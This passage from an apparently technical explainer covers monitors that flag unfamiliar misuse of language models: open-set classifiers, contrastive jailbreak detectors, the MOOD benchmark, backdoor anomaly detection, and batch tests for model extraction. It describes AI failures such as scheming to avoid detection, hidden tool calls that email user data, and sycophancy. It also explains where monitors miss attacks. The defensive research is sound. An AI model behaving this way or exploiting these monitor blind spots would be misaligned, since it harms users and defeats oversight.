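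A firmware request gets the scores (4,6,1), which the ordinary classifier turns into an 88% probability of malware. The request is √(3² + 2² + 2²), or 4.12, from the malware centre, so F is 0.97. Malware ranks first, so its weight is 1 − (2/3)(0.97), or 0.35, and its score falls from 6 to 2.11. Coding help ranks second, with its centre 6.40 away, and its score falls by a third, while the lowest-ranked class's score is unchanged.

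| Outcome | Original score | Revised score | Ordinary probability | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help | 4 | 2.67 | 12% | 7% |
| Malware | 6 | 2.11 | 88% | 4% |
| Password theft | 1 | 1.00 | 1% | 1% |
| Unknown | – | 5.22 | – | 88% |

A more typical malware request, with scores of (1,7,3), is only 1 unit from the malware centre. OpenMax gives it a 99% probability of being malware and 0.3% of being unknown.

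All the scores here are positive. Multiplying a negative score by a weight below 1 raises it, so a builder should check whether a classifier's scores can be negative before copying the formula.

### How well it worked on photographs

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained to recognize 1,000 classes of photograph. The test had 50,000 pictures from those classes, 15,000 from other classes and 15,000 artificial patterns. OpenMax handled 3,450 more pictures correctly than the same network with the best probability threshold, and 9,847 more than the network with no way to reject pictures. It did particularly well on the artificial patterns, but often failed on real objects that closely resembled a known class, such as a kind of shark that wasn't among the 1,000 classes.

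"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proves that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but the proof is based on distance between score vectors. If the network gives a new kind of attack the same scores as ordinary coding help, the attack is not far away in that space and the guarantee does not apply. OpenMax also has several settings, which the paper recommends choosing with a sample of unknown inputs, so the builder needs some examples to represent attacks that haven't been seen yet.

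*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) reports better results with a version that models the scores directly and needs no class centres. Many other researchers have moved away from this kind of method. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) attributes the change to the computation that extreme-value scores require, and notes that simple thresholds on a network's outputs remain common.

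### Improving the classifier instead

The best argument for a simple threshold comes from *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021). The standard tests at the time divided an image dataset into known and unknown classes. For CIFAR-10, the network learned six of the ten classes and had to recognise pictures from the other four as new. TinyImageNet, a harder test, had 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Across these tests and three methods, a network's accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with its AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

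Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks have better calibrated confidence, so low confidence from them is a better sign that an input belongs to a new class. This is only a partial explanation, since good calibration on familiar classes does not guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar ones.

They then trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied copies of its training pictures and other standard improvements. They also replaced the highest probability with the highest logit, the score before the softmax step. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so with two classes, logits of (10, 6) and (5, 1) both give a top probability of 98%. The highest logit still distinguishes the two cases (10 versus 5), and it tends to be smaller for unfamiliar inputs.

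The table compares the results with ARPL+CS, a specialised method that learns what lies outside each class and generates confusing examples for training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | TinyImageNet (AUROC) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, as first reported | 0.677 | 0.577 | 0.790 |
| Highest probability, better training | 0.901 | 0.827 | 0.928 |
| Highest logit, better training | 0.936 | 0.830 | 0.946 |
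| ARPL+CS, as first reported | 0.910 | 0.782 | 0.930 |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 0.939 | 0.825 | 0.945 |

Most of the improvement came from better training, after which the specialised method had no advantage on average. Any open-set method should therefore be compared with a well-trained classifier that uses a threshold.

Photographs of lorries and porcupines differ in so many ways that a network may detect the new class without having learned much about either. Vaze and colleagues built a harder benchmark in which they controlled how similar the unknown classes were to the known ones. They measured similarity between birds by recorded features such as bill shape and breast colour, and between ImageNet classes by distance in ImageNet's tree of categories.

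| Known classes | Highest logit: easy / hard unknowns (AUROC) | ARPL: easy / hard unknowns (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.835 / 0.755 |
| 50 aircraft types | 0.907 / 0.823 | 0.870 / 0.777 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.787 / 0.728 | 0.793 / 0.740 |

Both methods did worse on unknown classes that resembled known ones. The number of unknown classes mattered much less, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 of them on ImageNet lowered the results by only about 0.6 percentage points. The results were also less closely correlated with ordinary accuracy on ImageNet than on the standard tests. Across different types of network, the correlation was 0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones, although it was almost perfect within one family of networks.

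### Training on examples of the unknown

A builder can also collect miscellaneous outsiders and train an extra "none of these" class on them. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, tested whether this helps with outsiders unlike those used in training. They tried all 15 combinations of three ways to train a network and five ways to score its outputs on three sets of ImageNet classes.

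In one set, the known classes were some hunting dog breeds. Other hunting dog breeds served as outsiders in training, and other four-legged animals appeared only in the test. Besides the extra class, the experiments included entropic open-set loss, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given an outsider.

| Training | Other dogs, highest probability | Other animals, highest probability | Other dogs, highest logit | Other animals, highest logit |
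|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known breeds only | 0.702 | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.852 |
| Extra "none of these" class | 0.865 | 0.762 | 0.783 | 0.821 |
| Even probabilities for outsiders | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.924 | 0.829 |

The figures are AUROCs. Training on other dogs greatly improved the detection of new pictures of those breeds. It did much less for the other animals, and the network trained without any outsiders detected them best. This agrees with the earlier mathematical result that a classifier with an "unknown" class learns to detect the kinds of examples used to represent the unknown in training. A monitor with an "other attacks" class has the same limitation if all its examples come from a few old jailbreak families.

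Bisgin and colleagues also argue strongly against judging these methods by AUROC. In another set of pictures, where the unknowns were objects such as vehicles and food, the highest logit had a better AUROC than OpenMax (0.979 against 0.954) when both used the network trained to give even probabilities. But when they set each threshold so that only 1 in 1,000 unknown pictures passed as known, OpenMax accepted and correctly labelled 36% of the known pictures, compared with 21% for the highest logit. On the hunting dogs, neither method was consistently better, and OpenMax needed different settings for different data.

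Strict thresholds substantially reduced the share of known dogs labelled correctly in every case. For the network trained only on known breeds, with a threshold that let through 1% of the other animals, the highest-logit method accepted and correctly labelled 28% of the known dogs. Without any rejection, the network labelled 68% of them correctly.

### What "unknown" means for a misuse monitor

The meaning of "unknown" depends on which classes the builder has defined. If every class is a jailbreak family, an ordinary request for a recipe also counts as "unknown".

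| Known classes | What belongs under "unknown" |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak families | New families and nearly all ordinary use |
| Kinds of harm | New kinds of harm and nearly all ordinary use |
| Kinds of legitimate use | New legitimate use and every attack |
| Legitimate uses and known attacks | New legitimate use and new attacks |

The last arrangement is usually the most useful, because it keeps familiar requests out of the "unknown" group. Jailbreak family and kind of harm are separate properties, since a role-play prompt may ask for malware or for a weapon, so a builder who wants to track both needs two sets of labels.

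Some mistakes that count heavily in image tests matter less for a misuse monitor. An image classifier that labels an unfamiliar shark as a hammerhead has made an error, but a monitor that labels a new kind of malware as "malware" has still caught it. The dangerous case is a new attack that resembles legitimate use. The results on similar classes suggest that an "unknown" outcome is least reliable for such attacks, although photographs are only indirect evidence about prompts.

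The finding about logits also does not transfer directly to the simplest monitors, because a probe with one score for "unsafe" has no separate score for "safe". A score near the probe's boundary means the probe is uncertain, but an unfamiliar request may score far from the boundary on either side. To recognise such a request as unknown, the monitor needs scores for several classes or a measure of distance.

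Someone must then decide what happens to unknown requests. Suppose a million requests include 5,000 from new customers and 20 from a new attack family. The monitor marks 80% of both groups as unknown, along with 0.1% of the familiar traffic. That makes about 5,000 unknown requests, of which 16 are attacks. Blocking them all would reject most of the new customers' requests, but 5,000 may be few enough for a second model to review.

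The right response to an "unknown" result depends on the service. A company whose assistant should only answer questions about its own products can reasonably refuse any unfamiliar request. A general chatbot often gets unfamiliar requests, so its operator might let most of them through and hold only those that involve running commands or sensitive subjects.

Bendale and Boult leave the decision to the system's designer, but suggest that people could label rejected inputs so that the system can learn new classes. Their 2015 paper, *Towards Open World Recognition*, describes a method that adds classes this way while still rejecting outliers. At the coding company, a reviewer could confirm that the firmware requests come from a heating-repair business and add a class for them. The reviewer should be careful about what enters that class, because an intruder's firmware requests would then look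 familiar too.

### Comparing distances to normal use and to known attacks

Representational Contrastive Scoring, from Hua and colleagues, is meant to address the related problem of monitors treating every unfamiliar request as an attack. It scores a prompt by subtracting its distance to malicious examples from its distance to benign ones.

The first step is to choose a layer of the protected model. Hua and colleagues used 100 pairs of nearly identical prompts, with one harmless and one harmful prompt in each pair. For example, a question about how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site might be paired with one about how to snipe a person there. For each layer, they measured how wide a gap a linear classifier could leave between the harmless and harmful groups, how tightly each group clustered, and how far apart the groups' centres were relative to their spread. In LLaVA, layers 14 to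 16 of 32 scored best. The combined measure correlated above 0.8 with the detectors' actual performance, so a builder can pick a layer without testing a detector on each one.

The detectors use the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer. Averaging over all the tokens instead lowered the Mahalanobis version's AUROC from 0.986 to 0.738. A small network then compresses the 4,096 activations to 256 numbers. It is trained to keep examples from the same dataset together and to push the benign and malicious centres apart. Without this compression, AUROC was 0.950.

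Training used 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious prompts. The malicious ones included two types of attack from the JailbreakV-28K collection, and the test used a third type, FigStep, which writes the harmful request inside an image. The rest of the test prompts also came from datasets not used in training, so both the legitimate prompts and the attacks were partly new.

| Detector | Representation | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
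|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.789 | 71% | 27% |
| JailDAM with a malicious model added | CLIP | 0.915 | 93% | 24% |
| Logistic regression on labelled examples | FLAVA | 0.617 | 38% | 18% |
| Nearest-neighbour contrast | LLaVA | 0.977 | 94% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis contrast | LLaVA | 0.986 | 97% | 15% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence for using known attacks. Hua and colleagues gave JailDAM a second autoencoder, trained on malicious inputs, and used the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915 with the same representation. Labelled attacks were not enough by themselves, since logistic regression was also trained on them and did only slightly better than chance with FLAVA's representation.

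FigStep made up 150 of the 900 attacks in the test, and the figures in the table combine all of them, so a high overall recall could hide a weaker result on FigStep. The false positive rates are also too high for most services. Hua and colleagues set the thresholds on data from the same sources as the training examples, and 10% to 15% of the new benign prompts exceeded them. With Qwen2.5-VL as the protected model, the rate was 18% to 25%.

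### Why a contrastive score needs a rejection rule

Subtracting one distance from the other loses the information that a request is far from both clusters. Suppose the benign cluster is centred at (0,0) and the malicious one at (6,0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The last column of the table adds a rejection rule, which marks a request as unknown if it lies more than 4 units from both centres. Only about 1 in 3,000 ordinary benign requests lie that far from their own centre.

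| Request | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | Contrastive score | Rejection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benign, at (0,0) | 0 | 6 | −6 | Known |
| Typical attack, at (6,0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | Known |
| Halfway between, at (3,0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | Known |
| Far to one side, at (3,40) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 0 | Unknown |
| Far beyond the benign cluster, at (−20,0) | 20 | 26 | −6 | Unknown |

The request at (3,40) is unlike anything in the training data, yet it gets the same ambiguous score as a borderline request between the clusters. The one at (−20,0) gets the same score as a perfectly typical benign request. Scores in this example always lie between −6 and 6, because the two distances can't differ by more than the distance between the centres.

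The real detectors first scale every vector to the same length, so no prompt can be as far away as these two requests, but a prompt can still be roughly equally far from both groups. A builder could keep the contrastive score and add the rejection rule to restore an "unknown" outcome. This would also bring back some of the false alarms on new legitimate use that the contrastive score was designed to avoid.

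### Multi-turn attacks and the first few examples

Hua and colleagues also tested their detectors on SafeMTData, a set of gradual multi-turn attacks. They added between 0 and 50 of these attacks to the training data and tested on another 100. Accuracy on these attacks was 11.2% when the training data included none of them. With 5 to 10 examples, the detectors caught most of the attacks, and performance on the original test stayed about the same.

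A rejection rule would probably not have prevented the failure. Hua and colleagues say it happened because the attacks were close to benign prompts, and a rule that flags distant points does not catch those.

To explain the quick recovery, the paper estimates how many examples the detector needs to locate a new cluster of attacks. The number grows roughly in proportion to r + 1, where r is the number of directions in which the attacks vary, so a few examples are enough if the compression leaves only one or two such directions. For r = 2 the estimate is 44·C, where C is an unmeasured constant. The paper uses a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for C because it fits the results, so the calculation makes the quick recovery plausible but doesn't independently predict it.

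The practical result is still useful, since a company can collect ten examples of a new attack much sooner than a thousand. But the examples came from the same dataset as the test, so they closely matched the attacks the detectors had to catch. The detector also misses nearly all instances of a new attack until it has some examples, so someone must find the first few by other means, such as a user report, a red-team exercise or a second monitor that reads the model's responses.

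## Monitoring model behaviour and groups of requests

A monitor can also watch for failures by the model itself, such as lying about a task or sending a user's data to a third party. These failures can happen without an attacker, and known examples are scarce. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of runs by its coding agents over five months. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity. A developer who relied on real failures would therefore have few examples for training a classifier.

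The normal range also changes, because a new model phrases its answers differently and a new tool brings commands that no earlier session contained. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested safety classifiers that read a model's embeddings and found that they failed once artificial drift in the embeddings reached 1% to 2%. It recommends retraining such classifiers with every model update. One-class monitors have the same weakness because they also score positions in a representation.

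Normal behaviour also depends on the task. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions from an attacker. The detector compared the model's responses with a baseline. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out data, but its false positive rate was 92% on realistically varied inputs. Comparing each response only with normal responses to the same prompt cut the rate to 30%, and the detector still caught every strong attack. This requires a baseline for each prompt, which a service with open-ended requests doesn't have.

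### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark that tests whether monitors catch failures nobody foresaw. Existing guard models are poorly suited to such a test because their training data already cover so many known failures. Finding several new kinds of failure would be a research project in itself, and developers would soon train guard models on them.

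The team instead trained its own monitors and left seven known kinds of failure out of the training data. The guard models were trained on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. One language model wrote the answers, with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second judged them. The underlying models' pretraining data may still have covered all seven failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn mainly in later training which behaviour is acceptable.

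| Unforeseen failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The assistant answers a harmful request hidden by a jailbreak |
| Missing tools | It invents a tool, or reports success after a tool returned an error |
| Hidden tool calls | It uses a tool for something the user didn't ask for and keeps quiet about it |
| Insecure code | It writes code with a security hole |
| Scheming | Its written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection |
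| Extreme sycophancy | It flatters the user and endorses whatever they believe |
| Controlling | It steers the user towards actions that will harm them |

In one example of a hidden tool call, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails the user's profile and conversation history to someone else before answering correctly. The first four failures involve unusual prompts, while the last three involve ordinary prompts with unusual responses.

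Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold t so that

P(S(x) > t) = 0.01

for safe conversations like those in training, where S is the monitor's score. With 2,160 such conversations in the test, about 22 exceeded the threshold. They then measured recall for each failure separately.

To combine a guard model with an out-of-distribution detector, they used a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·S_OOD(x).

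They set the weight λ to the largest value that did not reduce recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, so they never tuned it on the unforeseen failures. They tried perplexity, Mahalanobis distance, and the average of the two after putting them on a common scale. The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, Google's open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
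|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
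| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unforeseen | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper averages recall over all eight sets, including the familiar one. Over the seven unforeseen failures alone, adding both detectors raised recall by about eight points, but the monitor still missed three-fifths of the conversations.

The high recall on controlling behaviour may be partly due to the training data. A judge model searched the guard's training conversations for each failure and flagged controlling behaviour in 7.8% of them, and each of the other failures in less than 3%. Feng and colleagues attribute such matches mostly to mistakes by the judge.

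### Why some failures stayed hidden

Perplexity averages over every token, so it rises most when much of the text is unusual. Flattery fills a sycophantic reply, but a deceptive tool call may contain only a few odd tokens, as when a user asks for a pizza and the assistant opens a mortgage calculator. Suppose ordinary tokens have a log-loss (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) of 2 and odd ones 8. In a 500-token conversation, 150 odd tokens raise the average to 3.8, but ten raise it only to 2.12. Adding perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool calls, probably because tool calls follow a rigid format that a language model predicts easily.

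The Mahalanobis score depends on where a conversation falls in the guard model's activations. Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in the activations of a larger guard, based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay near that line, so distance added relatively little to the guard's own score. Tool deception and insecure code lay farther away and had the largest relative gains, but from almost nothing. With this guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%. Perhaps the guard's own score marked these conversations as so clearly safe that a modestly weighted distance score could not outweigh it.

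The guard's training on labelled harm also made the Mahalanobis distance more useful. The distance raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8% when computed from the guard's activations, but only to 39.4% when computed from those of the original Gemma model. LoD also depended on a representation learned from labelled examples. Five guard models together did no better than one, with an average recall of 37.1%, because their scores were highly correlated.

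Mahalanobis distance added 12 points to average recall at a 2% false positive rate, but under a stricter threshold of 0.5%, the detectors added only about one to two points. Even 0.5% is ten times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production classifiers refused, so these scores are better suited to selecting conversations for review than to blocking them. Mahalanobis distance also flagged nearly all of MOOD's harmless conversations in Swahili.

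### Larger guards and more varied training data

Feng and colleagues report that a small guard model with extra detectors can match a guard 20 times larger without them. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 36.7%, while the 32-billion-parameter guard alone averaged 36.0%. The smaller guard did better on scheming (43% against 25%) and worse on controlling behaviour (74% against 86%).

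The Gemma 2 family does not show the same advantage. The 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter guard alone. Detectors improved the average at every size in both families, but only one family supports the claim about a factor of 20.

The other obvious remedy is more varied training data. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the unforeseen failures to the guards' training. Any improvement could come partly from similarity between two failures, such as the two kinds of tool deception, so they compared two arrangements. In the "union", six guards each train on a different extra failure, and a conversation counts as caught if any of the six flags it. In "all but one", a single guard trains on all six. Neither arrangement trains on the failure being tested.

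| Failure under test (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard | Union | All but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

If variety itself helped, the single guard should beat the union. It clearly beat it only for scheming and hidden tool calls, and Feng and colleagues conclude that variety is not a reliable remedy. But the comparison favours the union, because six guards that are each allowed a 1% false alarm rate can together reach a rate of up to 6%.

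The all-but-one guards averaged 51.8% on the seven failures, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors, so labelled examples of *other* failures helped more than the out-of-distribution scores did. The gain may be smaller than it seems, because the added sets contain only unsafe conversations. A guard trained on one kind of tool deception may have partly learned to flag tool use, and false alarms on the original safe conversations might not reveal this. The gain also varied between models. The all-but-one guard based on Qwen2.5 32B caught only 0.5% of hidden tool calls.

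### Anomalies in an agent's actions

An agent's actions often make sense only in context. Deleting a folder is normal if the user asked for it and alarming if the task was to summarise a report. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first tested methods that ignore this context. It turned each step of a session into a vector, averaged the vectors, and applied standard one-class methods such as a one-class SVM. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, stayed below 0.70. For comparison, a detector that flags every session scores 0.67 on a test where half of the sessions are abnormal.

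Averaging hides a single odd step, as it does with perplexity. If one step in a 20-step session lies 10 units from normal, the average moves by only half a unit. Training a model to match each task with a suitable sequence of actions raised F1 to about 0.82. That version worked poorly across formats and ignored the order of the steps, so the project moved to a model that processes the steps in order.

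*TraceAegis* (2025) models normal procedure more explicitly, building a profile from each tool's inputs and outputs and the order in which an agent calls the tools. It collects these from network logs, so it works even when an operator cannot see the agent's prompts or reasoning. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), TraceAegis reported an F1 above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. A new tool or procedure would therefore need a new template. The same paper gives an average precision of 94% to 99% for MindGuard, which detects malicious instructions planted in tools. MindGuard needs the model's internal attention weights, which a company that rents its model from another usually cannot get.

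*TrajAD* (2026) uses a discriminative method and generates the missing examples of failure. It alters a step in successful sessions and completes the rest to produce labelled failures. A language model trained on both successful and failed sessions then checks each new session as it proceeds and can stop the agent before the next step. TrajAD recognised and located the faults better than general-purpose models did. As with artificial points in one-class methods, the result depends on how closely the generated failures resemble real ones.

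### Unusual processes behind ordinary outputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look fine. Researchers mostly test it on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, because models that deceive of their own accord are not readily available. The defender starts with trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally.

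*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fitted detectors to the activations and other internal features of models on trusted prompts. This is ordinary one-class detection in a different representation, and an attacker who can shape the activations may be able to defeat it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) does not use activations. Its method makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records how well each copy predicts the trusted examples and the output under test. If the same internal process produced both, the same alterations should make both predictions worse.

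The score is the average correlation

(1/n) Σ Corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where ℓ is the prediction loss, zᵢ is one of n trusted examples, ŷ is the model's own output for input x, and w varies over the altered copies. Suppose four copies have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted example. An input with losses of 2, 3, 5 and 6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it and looks normal. An input with losses of 3, 5, 5 and 3 has a correlation of 0, which suggests a different process.

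Keenan and colleagues also give a reason to expect this pattern. A backdoor that relied on the weights behind normal answers would damage those answers and probably be noticed, so a stealthy one has to change the weights in directions that don't affect normal behaviour.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) | Best of four activation-based detectors (AUROC) | Correlation method (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
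| A fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to keep activations looking normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are excellent, but they come from planted backdoors in fairly small models, and natural failures may not be so separate from normal processing. The method also takes much more compute than reading activations, because it needs repeated runs and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm flags from a monitor that needs less compute. New legitimate use could still cause false alarms. In their image experiments, harmless pictures from another dataset formed their own clusters, far from the normal ones.

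Detection improved when the method could compare test inputs with one another as well as with the trusted set, because such comparisons can reveal an anomaly that several inputs share. On image models in which only 0.1% of the training pictures carried a backdoor, a measure of protection rose from 0.63 to 0.70, where 0.5 means no benefit.

### Testing a batch of requests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. For a misuse monitor, one set is normal traffic and the other is a batch of recent requests. The batch may differ clearly from normal traffic even if every request in it could plausibly be legitimate.

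One common test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a function k that measures the similarity of two requests, the squared discrepancy between a batch X and a reference set Y is

average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

The first two terms measure similarity within each set, and the third measures similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. The builder sets the threshold by comparing batches of normal traffic with each other, so this is a one-class method for groups of requests.

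Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, ran the test on batches of 1,500 requests to detect people copying a model by collecting its answers. The test caught 59.0% of batches when attacks made up 5% of requests, 93.7% when they made up 10%, and all batches when they made up 25% or more. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal batches. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance caught 70.5% of batches with 5% attacks, but wrongly flagged 14.2% of normal batches.

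*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the idea to jailbreaks. It addresses automated attacks that revise a prompt until it passes monitors that judge one interaction at a time. The test compares a model's activations on incoming prompts with those on an attack-free reference set. It adapts to the difference it finds and returns an anomaly score and the features that account for the score. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

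The features also revealed two groups of jailbreaks: direct requests and requests wrapped in extra scaffolding. These lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear classifier trained on one group could miss the other, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, explain how an adaptive test of this general kind can work. They learn a function f(x) that estimates the logarithm of the batch's density divided by the density of normal data, by minimising

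Σ_reference w·(e^f(x) − 1) − Σ_batch f(x),

where w corrects for the sizes of the two sets. The first sum discourages high values of f where normal data are common, and the second rewards high values where the batch has points. The test statistic is −2 times the minimum. A very flexible f would find patterns in pure chance, so they build it from a small number of local bumps and run the whole procedure on anomaly-free batches to see how large the statistic gets by accident.

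This partly solves the problem of not knowing q, the density of attacks, because a batch with enough attacks contains evidence about them even if it is unlabelled.

### How legitimate traffic dilutes the signal

If attacks make up a share ε of the batch, its density divided by the normal density is

1 + ε·[q(x)/p(x) − 1].

Suppose 2% of normal requests and 40% of attacks ask the model to decode a string. Such requests are 20 times as common among attacks as in normal traffic, but only 1.19 times as common in a batch where 1% of requests are attacks.

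A simple test counts the decoding requests in each batch of 1,500 requests and flags the batch if there are 44 or more. Normal batches contain 30 on average, and about 1% of them reach that threshold.

| Attacks in the batch | Expected decoding requests | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1% |
| 15 (1%) | 36 | 9% |
| 30 (2%) | 41 | 36% |
| 75 (5%) | 59 | 99% |

At a 5% attack share, about half of the decoding requests in the batch are attacks, so a reviewer who opens a flagged batch can start with those requests. At 1%, the six extra decoding requests are too few to stand out from ordinary variation, which has a standard deviation of about 5.4. Larger batches help only slowly, because the excess grows in proportion to the number of requests, n, while random variation grows with √n. The number of requests needed is therefore proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the attack share. Detecting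 a 1% share as reliably as a 5% share takes about 25 times as many requests, or 37,500.

Dilution matters less if attacks leave signs that almost never occur in normal use. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) works out this case for a different problem, detecting when a provider secretly answers some requests with another model. If a fraction r of the substituted responses carries such a sign, the number of requests needed to see at least one with probability 1 − δ is

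ln(1/δ) / (ε·r).

With ε = 1%, r = 40% and δ = 5%, that is 749 requests. Halving ε doubles the number instead of quadrupling it. But a monitor that reads requests one at a time could also flag such a sign, so batch tests are most useful when the evidence in each request is weak.

### Batch tests on real traffic

These calculations assume that normal requests are independent, but real users often act together. For example, hundreds of students can ask about the same problem before a homework deadline. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested several detectors on whole weeks of real chat logs. The MMD test was supposed to raise false alarms in 1% of weeks but raised them in 11.6%. Liu and colleagues had drawn their normal batches at random from the same collections as the reference data, which removes this kind of coordination.

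The number of false alarms depends on how often the test runs. With one batch a week, a false-alarm rate of 11.6% produces about six false alarms a year, which an investigator could handle. A service with a million requests a day would fill 667 batches of 1,500, so the same rate would produce 77 false alarms a day, compared with two at a rate of 0.3%.

Khilar's own detector looks for groups of accounts whose requests are jointly unusual, and sets its threshold from whole past weeks. On 17 later weeks not used to design it, the detector caught 86% to 100% of simple copying campaigns, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. The campaign made up a large part of the monitored accounts in those tests, but when it made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. Legitimate groups running a mathematics benchmark from several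 accounts also set off an earlier version in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did.

How an operator groups requests can matter more than which test it uses. With 100 attacks in a million requests, a random batch of 1,500 contains 0.15 attacks on average, too few for any batch test to detect. If all 100 came from two accounts that had sent 500 requests each, grouping by account would show that attacks made up 10% of those accounts' requests. To monitor the model's own behaviour, an operator can group sessions by model version and compare a new version's first day with its predecessor's. This could reveal a problem too slight to notice in any one session, although intended improvements would also show up as differences.

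## Checking false alarms when legitimate use changes

A threshold produces the intended false positive rate only on traffic that resembles the calibration set. The coding company might set its threshold to flag 1% of last year's requests, then find that it flags most of a new customer's firmware work. A builder can find such problems before launch by testing the monitor on legitimate requests of kinds missing from the calibration set.

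### Setting the threshold and checking it

For a target false positive rate α, the builder sets the threshold τ so that a share α of the calibration set C scores above it. The builder then chooses a separate set of legitimate requests, B, which takes most of the effort, and measures the realised false positive rate on it.

Most of the work lies in choosing B.

1. **Fix τ on the calibration set and leave it alone.** Adjusting it after looking at B turns B into calibration data.
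2. **Collect several sets that each differ from C in a known way.** One might come from another product or customer, another might be in a different language, and a third might be more recent.
3. **Report each set separately.** If a monitor flags every request in a language that makes up 1% of traffic, the overall rate rises by only about one percentage point.
4. **Read a sample of the flagged requests.** Some may be real misuse, and labels can be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard model, found that an English benchmark had labelled a stand-up routine about women as harmful.

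A small set of requests gives only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If the true rate is 1%, a set of 500 requests will contain five false alarms on average, but could easily contain anywhere from one to ten. Even if the monitor flags none of the 500, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

An operator can also run a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores live traffic but takes no action. Cunningham and colleagues used one to measure the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system. They had set the thresholds of the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both had lower refusal rates on production traffic. The refusal rate on new traffic can therefore fall below the target as well as exceed it. But a shadow deployment covers only current users, so it provides little evidence about future customers.

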